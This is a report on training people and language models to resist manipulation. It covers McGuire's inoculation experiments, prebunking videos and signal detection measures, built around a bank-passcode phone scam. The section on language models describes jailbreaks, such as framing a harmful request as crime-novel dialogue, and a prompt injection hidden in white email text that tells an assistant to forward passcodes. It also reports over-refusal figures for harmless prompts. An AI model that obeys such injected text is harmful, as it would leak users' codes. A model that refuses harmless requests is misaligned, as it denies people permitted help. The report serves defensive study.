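# Inoculation, forewarning and prebunking as training against manipulation, in people and in AI models

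## What resistance training is and how its success is measured

In this report, resistance training means any preparation that makes a person or an AI model harder to manipulate and that comes before the attempt at influence begins. Psychologists have studied it in people since the early 1960s, first as a defence against propaganda and later against misinformation, fraud and pressure to do wrong. Companies that build language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, face a similar problem because people try to talk the models into doing things the models were trained to refuse.

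A thief phones a woman, says he works in her bank's security department, and tells her that someone is trying to empty her account. He says he needs the six-digit code that has just arrived on her phone to stop the payment. The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) explains that with this one-time passcode and her password, he can log in to the bank's real website, reset the password and take over the account. In some cases the caller claims that somebody has used the victim's details to buy firearms, then passes her to a second criminal who poses as law enforcement. The FBI's complaint centre received more than 5,100 reports of account takeover between January and late November 2025, with losses above $262 million, though that count includes fake websites and emails as well as calls. In Britain, the banks' trade body, UK Finance (2026),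 counted 3.81 million cases of unauthorised fraud in 2025 and listed compromised passcodes among the criminals' methods.

Suppose someone had prepared the woman a week before the call. A supportive message would have given her reasons for her existing beliefs that a code is private and that keeping it private protects her money, without mentioning any argument for sharing it. An inoculation would have presented a weak version of such an argument, that the bank needs the code to block the payment, and refuted it by explaining that a bank can block a payment without the code. The psychologist William McGuire devised inoculation by analogy with vaccines. Prebunking is inoculation against misinformation. It usually teaches people to recognize manipulation techniques, which in this call are false urgency and borrowed authority.

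With a forewarning, she would have learned only that thieves posing as bank staff were calling customers, and she would have had to think of counterarguments herself. An if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, would have linked one cue to one response, such as "if a caller asks for my code, then I hang up". The FBI gives similar general advice and adds that customers should find the correct number and call it themselves. In a simulated scam, she would have received a staged call, either given up the code or kept it, and then received feedback on how she had done.

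### The ladder of outcomes

Any of these preparations can succeed at one level and fail at another. The lowest level is knowledge, where the woman can state that banks do not ask for codes by phone. The next is attitude, where she thinks sharing a code is dangerous, followed by intention, where she says she would hang up. Above these is behavior in a test, where she hangs up on a staged caller. The highest level is behavior in real life, where she hangs up on a thief.

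Researchers usually state how far a preparation moved people up a rung as an effect size, d. It is the difference between the averages of two groups, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores around their average):

d = (average of the trained group − average of the untrained group) / pooled standard deviation

"Pooled" means that the calculation combines the spread of both groups, giving the larger group more weight. If trained people handle an average of 14 out of 20 staged calls correctly, untrained people average 12, and the pooled standard deviation is 4 calls, then d = (14 − 12) / 4 = 0.5. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen trained person would outscore a randomly chosen untrained one about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but *Calculating and reporting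 effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, a primer for researchers, calls those values arbitrary and says that a d of 0.1 would matter a great deal if it reliably lowered suicide rates. Similarly, a small effect on money lost to thieves may matter more than a large effect on quiz scores.

A treatment can change people's intentions much more than it changes their behaviour. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions, then measured their behaviour. Intentions moved by d = 0.66 and behaviour by d = 0.36, a little over half as much. Correlational surveys also show a gap, with intentions accounting for 18 to 23 per cent of the variation in behaviour, according to *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*. Most of this research concerns activities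 like exercise, which people can put off but which nobody is pressing them to give up. But the gap also appears in cases closer to the bank call. *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* lists being more careful about disclosing personal information among the intentions that people fail to carry out.

Lower rungs may be even poorer guides to behaviour. *Scientific Impact on Socially Beneficial Behaviors*, a review of many kinds of behaviour-change programme, found that behaviour changed least when programmes targeted knowledge, beliefs, general attitudes or general skills, and most when they targeted access, social support and habits. The bank call illustrates a possible reason. The woman answers a questionnaire about codes when she is calm and has the topic in front of her. During the call, the thief frightens and rushes her while claiming to protect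 her from fraud, so she may never connect the call with what she learned about fraudsters.

Test results are hard to apply to everyday life because people in a test often know that it contains fakes. Some researchers have tried to narrow this gap. Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, built a 40-item test that mixes genuine emails with phishing (fraudulent messages that try to obtain credentials or money). They asked people whether each email was malicious and whether they would keep it, bin it or look into it further. This measures judgement and intended action, but not actual behaviour. Canfield, Davis and colleagues, in *Replication*, compared performance on a phishing test with logs of what the same people did on their own computers.

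### Catching fakes and trusting honest callers

The value of an effect size depends on the score used to calculate it. If the score counts only the fakes caught, the woman could get full marks by hanging up on everyone, including her real bank when it calls about a real theft. A fair test therefore needs both honest and manipulative items, and two measures. The hit rate, H, is the share of manipulative items a person flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of honest items they flag.

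Signal detection theory, which grew out of radar and perception research, uses those two numbers to measure both how well the woman tells fake calls from real ones and how suspicious a call must seem before she hangs up. The theory assumes that every call seems suspicious to her to some degree, and that fake calls seem more suspicious on average. The two sets overlap because some thieves are smooth and some bank clerks are clumsy. She hangs up on any call that passes her threshold of suspicion. Training could make fake calls easier for her to tell from real ones, or it could just lower her threshold.

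Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a normal score, which is the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, below which that proportion of the curve lies. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The first measure, d′ ("d-prime"), is discrimination, the distance in standard deviations between the average fake and the average honest item. A d′ of zero means the person cannot tell them apart. The second, c, is response bias, the position of the threshold relative to the point where the person leans neither way. A negative c means the person leans towards calling things manipulative, and a positive c means they lean towards letting them pass. d′ compares the two sorts of item, unlike the effect size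 d, which compares groups of people.

The woman takes a test of 100 fake calls and 100 genuine ones before and after training. Before training, she flags 60 of the fake calls and 30 of the genuine ones. Afterwards, she flags 75 fake calls and 45 genuine ones. The last row of the table shows what she would have scored after training if she had flagged the same 75 fake calls but still only 30 genuine ones.

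| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.253 | −0.524 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| After training | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.674 | −0.126 | 0.80 | −0.27 |
| Same hits, no extra false alarms | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.674 | −0.524 | 1.20 | −0.08 |

A trial that measured only hits would report a rise from 60 to 75 per cent. But d′ barely changes, from 0.78 to 0.80, while c shifts from a slight lean towards trust to a clear lean towards suspicion. The woman catches more fakes only because she is more suspicious of every call. In this example, even the number of correct answers shows no improvement, since she gets 130 of the 200 calls right both before and after training, compared with 145 in the last row.

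The pattern also appeared in the pilot study of *ShieldUp!* (2025), a mobile game designed to inoculate Indian users against online scams. Players got better at identifying scams but also became more sceptical of genuine offers, although the extra scepticism later wore off. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes a dispute among psychologists over whether prebunking in general helps people tell true information from false or only makes them more suspicious.

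A shift in bias can still be useful. A woman who believes a thief may lose her savings, which is far worse than losing a few minutes by hanging up on her real bank and ringing back. Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, weighed costs and benefits for phishing and concluded that work on response bias brought a greater net benefit than work on discrimination. However, whether such a shift is worthwhile depends on how common fakes are. If one bank call in twenty is fake, the training in the table leads people to refuse 19 extra genuine calls for every extra fake they catch. That may be acceptable for a private customer but ruinous for a clerk whose job is to answer the phone.

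The formulas also assume that both sets of items form bell curves of equal width. If the widths differ, d′ changes with the person's threshold even when their ability stays the same. The formulas also can't be used as they stand when someone flags all of the fakes or none of the honest items, because z has no finite value at 0 or 1. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the most common remedy is to adjust only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of fakes or honest items behind that rate. Gupta and Tanwisuth, in the study of language models described below, instead add 0.5 to each count of flagged items and 1 to each total before dividing, whether or not a rate is extreme.

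### The same arithmetic for language models

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large amount of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Each prediction error is used to slightly adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning continues this process on a much smaller set of examples, many of them conversations that end with the answer the developer wants, which is sometimes a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader (a person, another model or an automatic check) scores them, and further adjustments to the weights make high-scoring answers more likely. After that, the weights normally stay fixed, but the text the model receives changes from one conversation to the next. That text usually starts with a system prompt, which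 contains standing instructions from whoever runs the service.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its training taught it to refuse. If a model refuses to write a script for the bank call, for example, the user might ask for it as dialogue in a crime novel. Prompt injection places instructions in material that the model reads while doing a task. Suppose the woman has an AI assistant that summarises her email, and a thief sends her a message with an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward any passcode the assistant finds. The assistant should treat that instruction as part of the email's contents, not as an order.

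Developers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack produces the unwanted behaviour. The figure depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. An attack that works once in a hundred tries has a success rate of 1 per cent if each try counts as an attempt, but somebody who can make a hundred independent tries has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The opposite error is over-refusal, when a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Over-refusal has to be measured too, because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. Where refusal is the right response to an attack, the attack success rate is 1 − H and the over-refusal rate is F.

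In that study, *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), Gupta and Tanwisuth applied the two formulas to 13 models. They kept the requests the same and changed only the system prompt, counting the refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and the refusal of a safe one as a false alarm. The average c was 0.302 when the prompt put refusing harmful requests first and 0.553 when it put answering first, and the difference was in the same direction for all 13 models. Average c also fell as the prompts went from vague to explicit to explicit with a default for doubtful cases, from 0.506 to 0.435 to 0.363, while d′ barely changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). A model with the averages for the vague prompts would refuse about 75 per cent of unsafe requests and 4.6 per cent of safe ones. With the averages for the prompts that included a default, it would refuse about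 80 and 5.8 per cent. The woman's training had the same kind of effect, but the change here is smaller and the starting point much better. Discrimination depended mostly on the model.

The result is most reliable for the ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because each received 850 requests. The three leading commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, received only 28 to 30 each. An automatic judge labelled the answers, and a human checker agreed with 72 of 105 labels. Most of the unsafe requests asked plainly for harmful help without trying to trick the model, so the experiment tests refusal more than resistance to manipulation.

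Studies also need to define refusal carefully. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates three layers that a single refusal rate can combine: a filter that stops the request before or while the model answers, the model's own written refusal, and another filter on the finished text. On one set of difficult but harmless prompts, the first filter blocked 17.4 per cent of the requests to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model itself declined a further 6.2 per cent. Nearly three quarters of the apparent over-refusal therefore came from the filter. A filter can block a request without the model having learned to resist it, just as a bank can freeze a suspicious payment without teaching the customer to recognise fraud, so a study of training has to count filter blocks and the model's own refusals separately.

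Models have a ladder of outcomes too. A model may state a safety rule correctly, predict that it would refuse a given request, refuse it in a test, and still comply in use. The prediction is the closest equivalent to the woman's assurance that she would hang up. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses d′ and c to compare four models' predictions of their own refusals with what they did when tested. It used 300 base requests, from harmless to harmful, with two paraphrases of each.

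### When a model method is a counterpart

Whatever its name, a method for models counts as the counterpart of a human method only if it has the same input, works by the same process, and shows the same pattern of failure.

A system prompt that warns that some incoming messages may be manipulative, but offers no arguments against them, passes the test of input because a forewarned person gets the same kind of warning. The test of process is harder to pass, because a warning can give a person time to think up objections before the persuader arrives, whereas the model receives the warning and the attack as parts of one text. Fine-tuning on attacks raises another doubt about process, because it changes the weights directly and a developer can repeat it over thousands of examples, more than any person would sit through.

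Patterns of failure in people and models can be compared by whether protection extends to attacks that the training left out, whether it makes the target suspicious of honest requests, and whether it fades. The shift in c that Gupta and Tanwisuth measured is a match on suspicion of honest requests, at least for instructions to refuse. Fading looks like a mismatch, because a person forgets a lesson over weeks, while a model's weights stay the same until somebody changes them. A model that loses its resistance has therefore lost it for some other reason, such as a new attack or later fine-tuning.

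## Inoculation by weak attack and refutation

People tend to avoid arguments against what they believe, and they may never hear an objection to a belief that everyone around them shares. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, compared the holder of such a belief to somebody raised in a germ-free environment, who looks healthy but has no resistance to infection. The holder feels sure of the belief but has never had to defend it, so a strong attack can weaken it a lot. McGuire wanted to prepare people for such attacks by exposing them to weakened counterarguments, much as a vaccine exposes a patient to a weakened virus.

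To test the idea, he needed beliefs that had met almost no opposition, known as cultural truisms. After much pretesting, he found them in health, according to Foster (1968), in *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength*. Most students chose the top of a 15-point agreement scale for the statement that people should brush their teeth after each meal. They also agreed that penicillin had been a great benefit, that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray and that mental illness is not contagious. Because nearly everyone started close to 15, an attack could lower the scores a lot, and differences in prior opinion did not hide the effect of the treatment.

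It is less certain that the students had no arguments against these beliefs. Foster gave psychology undergraduates five minutes to write arguments against a set of statements. They wrote between two and three on average, and no fewer against truisms than against more disputed statements.

The rule that a passcode is private is close to a truism for the woman in the bank call. Her bank has told her this many times, and she has probably never heard anyone argue against it. On McGuire's account, she is vulnerable because she has no motive to defend a rule that she thinks nobody would challenge, and no practice in defending it.

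Inoculation is supposed to deal with both. When she reads that a caller may say the bank needs her code to block a payment, she realises that somebody could talk her out of the rule. Psychologists call this realisation "threat", and it is meant to make her want to defend the rule. It can come from the counterargument alone or from an explicit warning that an attack is likely. The refutation that follows, known as refutational preemption, gives her an answer she can reuse and an example of how to construct others. Over the next few days she may think of more reasons herself, for example that anyone who has the code can get into her account. The counterargument has to be weak enough for her to defeat. McGuire and his colleague Demetrios Papageorgis wrote in 1962 that it should stimulate a person's defences without overcoming them.

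McGuire therefore expected a supportive message to have little effect, because it contains no threat. The woman would think it stated the obvious and would have no motive to take in the reasons.

### The first experiment and its replication

Research on wartime propaganda had shown that messages giving both sides of an issue made people more resistant to later propaganda than one-sided messages did. But a two-sided message contains both support and refutation, so nobody knew which part caused the resistance. McGuire and Papageorgis separated them in an experiment published in 1961, which Vinson (1978) describes in detail in *Resistance to Persuasion*.

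The participants were introductory psychology students, who thought they were taking a test of analytical and verbal skill. In the first session each student received different kinds of defence for different truisms. A refutational defence raised arguments against the truism and rebutted them. A supportive defence contained only arguments for the truism. Two days later the students read strong attacks, which used the same arguments the refutational defence had rebutted, and then rated their beliefs on the 15-point scale.

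Students who received neither a defence nor an attack had an average belief score of 12.62. An attack with no prior defence lowered the average to 6.64, on the doubtful side of the scale. With a supportive defence it fell to 7.39, which was not significantly different from having no defence. With a refutational defence it fell only to about 10, so refutation prevented more than half of the damage. Yet before any attack, the supportive defence had produced the strongest beliefs, at 14.34. McGuire called this the paper tiger effect. Judging the two defences by how confident students felt just after reading them would have favoured the one that protected them less.

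The experiment also compared active with passive defence. In the active version, students saw a truism and a one-sentence objection and had to write the refutation themselves, some with an outline. In the passive version, they read a finished refutation, and some underlined its main points. If practice matters, writing should protect better than reading. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) note in *Sixty Years Later* that the average scores were much the same. Later inoculation researchers dropped the writing task. But the experiment was a poor test of practice. Foster reports that about half of the students who wrote without an outline produced one defensive argument or none, while those with an outline mostly reworded the outline.

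The original report gave too little statistical detail for anyone to calculate an exact effect size, and for six decades nobody directly replicated the experiment. Fransen and colleagues then did so in a preregistered study of 679 students from three Dutch universities. They first tested possible truisms in a pilot, where none of the original statements reached the average rating of 13 they had set as the threshold. They settled on one old belief, that antibiotics have been of great importance to mankind, and a new one, that it is of great importance to invest in education. Each student received an inoculation, a supportive essay or nothing, with the same treatment for both beliefs. The students rated their beliefs straight afterwards, read the attacks two to seven days later and then rated their beliefs again.

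| Treatment | Belief before the attack | Belief after the attack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 |
| Supportive essay | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 |
| None | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 |

The inoculated students' beliefs fell least. The paper tiger pattern also reappeared, with the supportive group's beliefs starting highest and falling furthest. The difference in the size of the fall was about d = 0.5 between inoculation and support, and about d = 0.4 between inoculation and no treatment. Fransen and colleagues estimate that the corresponding effects in 1961 were roughly 0.7 and 0.9.

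Even these smaller figures may overstate the benefit of inoculation. The first rating came after the treatment, so the supportive group had further to fall partly because the essay had just raised its scores. On the final ratings alone, the inoculated students scored 0.54 points higher than the supportive group and 0.60 higher than the untreated group, a d of a little under 0.3 in both cases. The researchers also excluded 188 people who scored below 10 on either belief at the first rating. Since that rating followed the treatment, the exclusions could have removed people whose belief the inoculation itself had weakened.

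The result also varied by topic. On education, the inoculated students' belief fell by 1.74 points and the untreated students' by 3.04. On antibiotics, the drops were 1.06 and 1.40 points, not a significant difference. Fransen and colleagues suggest that the antibiotics essays, which were more than sixty years old, had become less credible.

### The same arguments and new ones

In the first experiment, the attack repeated the arguments that the students had seen refuted. A thief would probably switch to a different argument. If the woman has learned why the bank does not need her code to block a payment, he may say instead that the police need it as evidence. In another 1961 study, Papageorgis and McGuire therefore asked whether refuting some arguments against a belief also protects it against others.

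McGuire returned to the question with 168 students at the University of Illinois. For each truism he prepared two pairs of counterarguments. One pair against yearly check-ups was that they would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation. The other was that they would encourage hypochondria and lead people to put off seeing a doctor about symptoms until the next check-up. A student might read a refutation of the first pair and then an attack based on either pair. Students read all the messages in a single session, with no gap between defence and attack. The table gives the average beliefs, again out of 15, for students who received the defence first. A dash means there was no refuted argument for the attack to repeat.

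| Defence | No attack | Attack with the refuted arguments | Attack with new arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.44 | – | 9.94 |
| Support only | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
| Refutation only | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Support and refutation | 12.62 | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Refutation alone gave almost complete protection against the arguments it had covered and none against new ones. Support alone did little. Together they worked nearly as well against new arguments as against the refuted ones. McGuire reasoned that the refutation had alarmed the students, who then looked for arguments and found them in the supportive message. The amount of reading is a poor explanation for the combined effect. Students who received both defences read twice as much, but the extra reading brought no benefit when the attack used the refuted arguments.

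McGuire found that giving students the defence after the attack worked just as well as giving it before, a result that fits the vaccine analogy badly. He thought the order might matter if more time passed between the messages.

McGuire also used time to explain why refutation alone had failed against new arguments, because two earlier experiments with gaps of two days and a week had found good protection. Vinson reports that in the experiment with the week's gap, an attack with no defence cut the average belief from 13.23 to 5.73. Students who had read refutations of different arguments ended at 8.70, and students who had read refutations of the same arguments did not differ significantly from that group. McGuire concluded that a threatened person needs time to collect supporting arguments. He predicted that protection against new arguments would grow for a while after the treatment and then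 shrink as the motivation wore off.

There is little direct evidence that people collect arguments. When students in the one-week experiment wrote down arguments against the attack, those who had received a refutational defence produced slightly more, but the difference could easily have been chance. Judges rated the quality of their arguments at 3.19 out of 5, against 3.01 for undefended students, which was also not a significant difference. The defence had a clearer effect on the students' opinion of the attack. Undefended students rated its credibility at about 54 out of 70, while those who had read a refutation of the arguments it used rated it at about 45. Refuting different arguments lowered the rating by a similar amount. Seeing two objections to a belief refuted may make people doubt the next objection, even if they have thought of no new arguments for the belief. The woman might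 distrust the story about the police simply because the story about blocking a payment turned out to be false.

### The pooled evidence

The main meta-analysis of this tradition, by John Banas and Stephen Rains (2010), combined 54 comparisons. Compared with no treatment, inoculation had an effect of d = 0.43 across 41 cases with 10,660 participants. This means that a randomly chosen inoculated person would resist better than a randomly chosen untreated one about 62 per cent of the time. Compared with a supportive message, the effect was d = 0.22 across 19 cases, or about 56 per cent by the same measure. The comparison with a supportive message is the harder test because it shows whether the weak attack and its refutation add anything to simply telling people that they are right. Fransen and colleagues point out that only about half of the studies included this comparison.

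These averages exclude McGuire's own experiments because he reported too few statistics. Most later researchers also studied contested subjects instead of truisms, and McGuire had warned that his results might not carry over. He argued that people who know that others disagree with them already have a reason to take in supporting arguments, so a supportive message should do relatively better and refutation should add less. Consistent with this, inoculation's advantage over support is more than twice as large in the Dutch replication, which used truisms, as in the meta-analysis, while its advantage over no treatment is about the same in both. The studies differ in other ways too, including how they measured resistance, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

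Banas and Rains found almost no difference in protection between attacks that used the refuted arguments (d = 0.49) and attacks that used new ones (d = 0.48). This is encouraging for the woman, since nobody can refute every story a thief might invent. Protection was about equal whether the attack came at once or after a moderate delay, with no sign of the early growth McGuire had predicted, and it had weakened after about two weeks. Later work on how quickly protection fades, and on boosters to restore it, mostly concerns prebunking.

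The averages have several weaknesses. Banas and Rains used a fixed-effects model, which estimates the effect in the studies they included. A random-effects model treats those studies as a sample of all the studies researchers might run, and usually gives wider margins of error. Banas and Rains repeated most of their tests with a random-effects model and reached consistent conclusions, so the choice probably matters little here. They also dropped outliers, which makes the literature look more uniform than it is. Most participants were students, who are younger than many victims of fraud and used to evaluating written arguments.

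The largest gap in the studies is that nearly all of them measured attitudes, the second rung on the ladder of outcomes, and not behaviour under pressure. McGuire had tested only one kind of attack, an authoritative-sounding message that students had to read, and he thought it risky to generalise to pressure from friends or from an authority figure who was physically present. A thief who poses as a bank's security officer is much more like that authority figure than like a written message.

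### Whether threat is necessary

Threat is essential in McGuire's explanation, because without it people have no reason to use the refutation. If he was right, treatments that create more threat should generally produce more resistance. Banas and Rains tested this prediction and found no significant increase in resistance.

Defenders of the theory reply that the test had little statistical power, meaning it was unlikely to detect a real effect. This reply has some merit, because every inoculation message mentions at least one counterargument, and on McGuire's account the counterargument is itself a threat. The meta-analysis could therefore compare treatments with somewhat more or less threat, but not treatments with and without it. If even a small threat is enough to put people on their guard, extra threat would add nothing, and the theory could still be correct.

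But this defence makes the claim that threat is indispensable very hard to test. If any refutation automatically contains enough threat, no experiment can remove the threat and keep the refutation. The supportive message is the closest thing to a treatment without threat, and it does protect less. But it also lacks a refutation, so we can't tell which of the two missing ingredients mattered.

The best evidence for threat is still McGuire's experiment with combined defences, where supportive arguments became useful only when accompanied by a refutation, as one would expect if the refutation supplied a motive. But this is a single experiment, and some of its averages rest on as few as 24 ratings. The drop in the attack's credibility could also explain the result without any threat. Measurement may be part of the difficulty, since a questionnaire about threat can measure either apprehension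 or motivation to defend one's view, and people can feel one without the other. Banas and Adam Richards examined that distinction in 2017.

Threat plausibly helps inoculation work, but nobody has shown that it is necessary. A bank writing an inoculation message should therefore make sure the refutation is clear and convincing, and has little reason to make the message more alarming in the hope of extra protection. Warnings that create threat without offering arguments are a separate method, which has been tested in its own trials.

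### How broad the protection is

The finding that inoculation works against "different" arguments is easy to overstate, because the arguments in McGuire's experiments were different objections to the same truism. Both pairs of arguments about check-ups, for example, concerned whether everyone should see a doctor once a year. Nobody expected reading about check-ups to help a student defend a different truism, such as one about toothbrushing.

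This kind of protection would help the woman resist new reasons for giving up her code. It might not protect her against a thief who never mentions a code and asks her to move her savings to a "safe account", because he is attacking a different belief, that her money is safe where it is. Whoever prepares her has to know in advance which belief the thief will attack.

A treatment aimed at a manipulation technique could protect people on more topics. A summary from the Institute for Public Relations describes an experiment on a petition that used people with science degrees to suggest that scientists disagree about climate change, though many of those people had no background in the subject. The inoculation explained how campaigners had used fake experts to mislead the public in other cases, so it shared a technique with the petition but not a topic. Prebunking has largely targeted techniques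 as well.

Fransen and colleagues argue that classical inoculation strengthens a particular belief, while training in techniques helps people recognise a manipulative message. They add that recognition may not be enough, because people can know a message is misleading and still be influenced by it. Training in techniques therefore protects more beliefs than classical inoculation does, but may protect each one less firmly.

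### Attacks on the inoculation itself

In the classical experiments, the attacks took no account of the defence. McGuire wrote the attack essays in advance and did not use them to discredit the refutations that some students had read. Real persuaders can adapt their attacks to the defence, because thieves as well as customers can see public messages about fraud.

Banas and Gregory Miller (2013), in *Inducing resistance to conspiracy theory propaganda*, tested the effect of inoculating people against an inoculation, which they call metainoculation. A message attacking the inoculation treatment made it less effective at protecting people against conspiracy propaganda. An inoculation is also an attempt to persuade, so people can learn to resist it much as they learn to resist other persuasion.

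A thief could use this on the phone by saying, "Your bank will have told you never to share a code," and then explaining that the advice is meant for calls from strangers and does not apply to the security department. He raises and refutes the woman's best argument before she can use it. She has no answer if her inoculation covered only the blocked payment, so a better one would also refute the claim that the usual rule has an exception. The thief can then adapt again. Developers of language models have the same problem with attackers who design jailbreaks around a known defence.

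The pooled figure of 0.43 therefore estimates protection against persuaders who do not adapt to the treatment. It may be about right for a mass email that a thief wrote last year, but the benefit could be considerably smaller against a caller who listens to the woman's objections and answers them.

### The protection of false beliefs

The method does not require the protected belief to be true. McGuire used purportedly factual information in both his defences and his attacks, and at the end of the session he told the students that he had written the messages as propaganda, without necessarily considering the evidence. One of the truisms he defended was that everyone should have a chest X-ray every year, which doctors no longer recommend for healthy people. A student fully protected by the treatment would have been slower to accept the better advice.

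A manipulator can exploit inoculation. Suppose a thief persuades a woman to transfer her savings and warns her that her bank will ring to say the transfer is a scam. He explains that bank staff say this to everyone because they are under orders to stop customers moving money out. When a real employee rings, she has already heard a weak form of the bank's warning, along with a refutation. She may take the call as proof that the thief was telling the truth.

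One answer to the objection is that honest inoculators have an advantage, because their refutations hold up when people check them. The woman can confirm with her bank that it does not need her code, while the thief has to hope that she asks nobody. But she needs the time and the inclination to check, and a thief works hard to deny her both. The classical experiments can't show whether honest inoculators have this advantage, because they did not compare true beliefs with false ones or let participants look anything up.

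The experiments also counted all resistance as success. Participants were supposed to reject every attack, and no group received a sound argument that should have changed their minds. In signal detection terms, the experiments measured a kind of hit rate but not false alarms, so they cannot distinguish people who became better judges of arguments from those who became more stubborn. A fairer trial would follow the inoculation with both a misleading attack and an honest correction, and would credit resistance to the attack only if people remained open to the correction.

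## Prebunking with games and videos

McGuire's style of inoculation depends on knowing which belief an attacker will target, which is hard with misinformation. New false stories appear faster than anyone can refute them, and in politics people often disagree about which stories are false. Manipulation techniques change much less. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) argue that people who can recognise a technique don't need to know in advance about the story that uses it.

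They picked five techniques: emotional language meant to provoke fear or outrage, false dilemmas that present two options as the only ones, scapegoating, attacks on a person instead of an argument, and incoherence, or arguments that contradict each other. The thief on the phone frightens the woman and gives her a false dilemma by telling her she must either read out the code now or lose her savings. If she had learned to notice false dilemmas, she might also notice one when another thief tells her to move her savings to a "safe account" before midnight.

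However, a technique is only a rough sign of dishonesty. Her real bank may also use urgent, frightening language when somebody is emptying her account, and a patient thief may sound calm. Much of the disagreement about prebunking is about how closely the techniques correlate with lying.

### A game and a video

Roozenbeek and van der Linden developed Bad News, an online game in which players run a fake news operation, creating and spreading misinformation on an imitation of Twitter. The game teaches six techniques: discrediting opponents, using emotional language, polarising groups, impersonating people through fake accounts, spreading conspiracy theories, and trolling, or provoking outrage (Tech4Humanity Lab, 2025). The designers weaken the dose of misinformation by making the examples silly enough that their flaws are obvious.

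Like the students in McGuire's active defence, Bad News players do some of the work themselves, but they produce attacks rather than refutations. The game is based on the hypothesis that people recognise a trick more easily once they have used it. A bank customer playing the thief, for example, would have to decide what the "security officer" knows about the account, why he is in a hurry and what he says when the victim hesitates.

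Roozenbeek and colleagues worked with Jigsaw, a unit of Google, to make five inoculation videos, one for each technique. The videos last about 90 seconds, and viewers only have to watch. Each video warns that somebody may try to mislead the viewer, explains what is wrong with the technique, and gives harmless examples, such as incoherent reasoning from the cartoon *Family Guy*. The examples are fictional, funny and nonpolitical because viewers might resist the lesson if they thought the video was attacking their side.

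In the first five experiments, 5,416 Americans watched either an inoculation video or a video about freezer burn. They then rated ten invented social media posts. Each post had a manipulative and a neutral version on the same subject, and each participant saw one of the two at random. The table shows how much each video widened the gap between ratings of manipulative and neutral posts, as an effect size d. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant.

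| Video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10* |
| False dilemmas | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10* | 0.11* |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The videos had smaller effects on outcomes further from what they taught. The simple average effect across the five videos was 0.50 for recognising the technique, 0.21 for trust and 0.17 for sharing. People can evidently learn to spot a false dilemma and still trust the post that contains it almost as much as before. The researchers repeated the emotional language experiment a year later and found larger effects (0.67, 0.44 and 0.34) in the same order. The sharing score measures only people's stated intention to share a post written for the test.

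### One question on YouTube

The same team then ran the videos on emotional language and false dilemmas as YouTube adverts, aimed at American adults who had recently watched a political or news video. Over 15 days, YouTube showed the adverts to about 5.4 million people, of whom 967,347 watched for at least 30 seconds. Within 24 hours, a random 30 per cent of these viewers saw one optional test question. One version gave a headline about a "horrific" TV show that was inspiring children to do dangerous stunts, and asked whether it contained a command, emotional language, a false dilemma or none of these. The team compared the answers of 11,432 viewers with those of 11,200 similar users who were asked the same questions without having seen a video.

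Viewers identified the technique about 5 per cent more often. The effect size was Cohen's h = 0.09, just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. Cohen's h measures the difference between two proportions, giving more weight to differences near 0 and 100 per cent. The effect was larger for the video on false dilemmas (h = 0.13) than for the one on emotional language (h = 0.05).

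An h of 0.09 corresponds to a gain of at most 4.5 percentage points, so the campaign needed at least 22 viewers for each extra right answer. At about five cents a view, each extra right answer cost at least $1.10 or so. That is cheap if the lesson lasts and people use it, but the study couldn't test whether it lasts, because half of the answers came within 18.4 hours of the video, or whether people use it, because YouTube does not release data on what they went on to watch.

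Every headline in the test contained a manipulation technique, so the study measured how often people recognized a technique but not how often they saw one that wasn't there. Someone who had just watched a video about emotional language might have chosen "emotional language" for any lively headline, including an honest one.

A newer trial on Instagram reported a much bigger gain. For *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to 375,597 users in Britain. Some later saw a poll asking whether a fictitious headline was manipulative. From 806 answers, the researchers calculated that viewers did 21 percentage points better than a control group and that the advantage persisted for five months. Viewers were also more likely to click a link to learn more.

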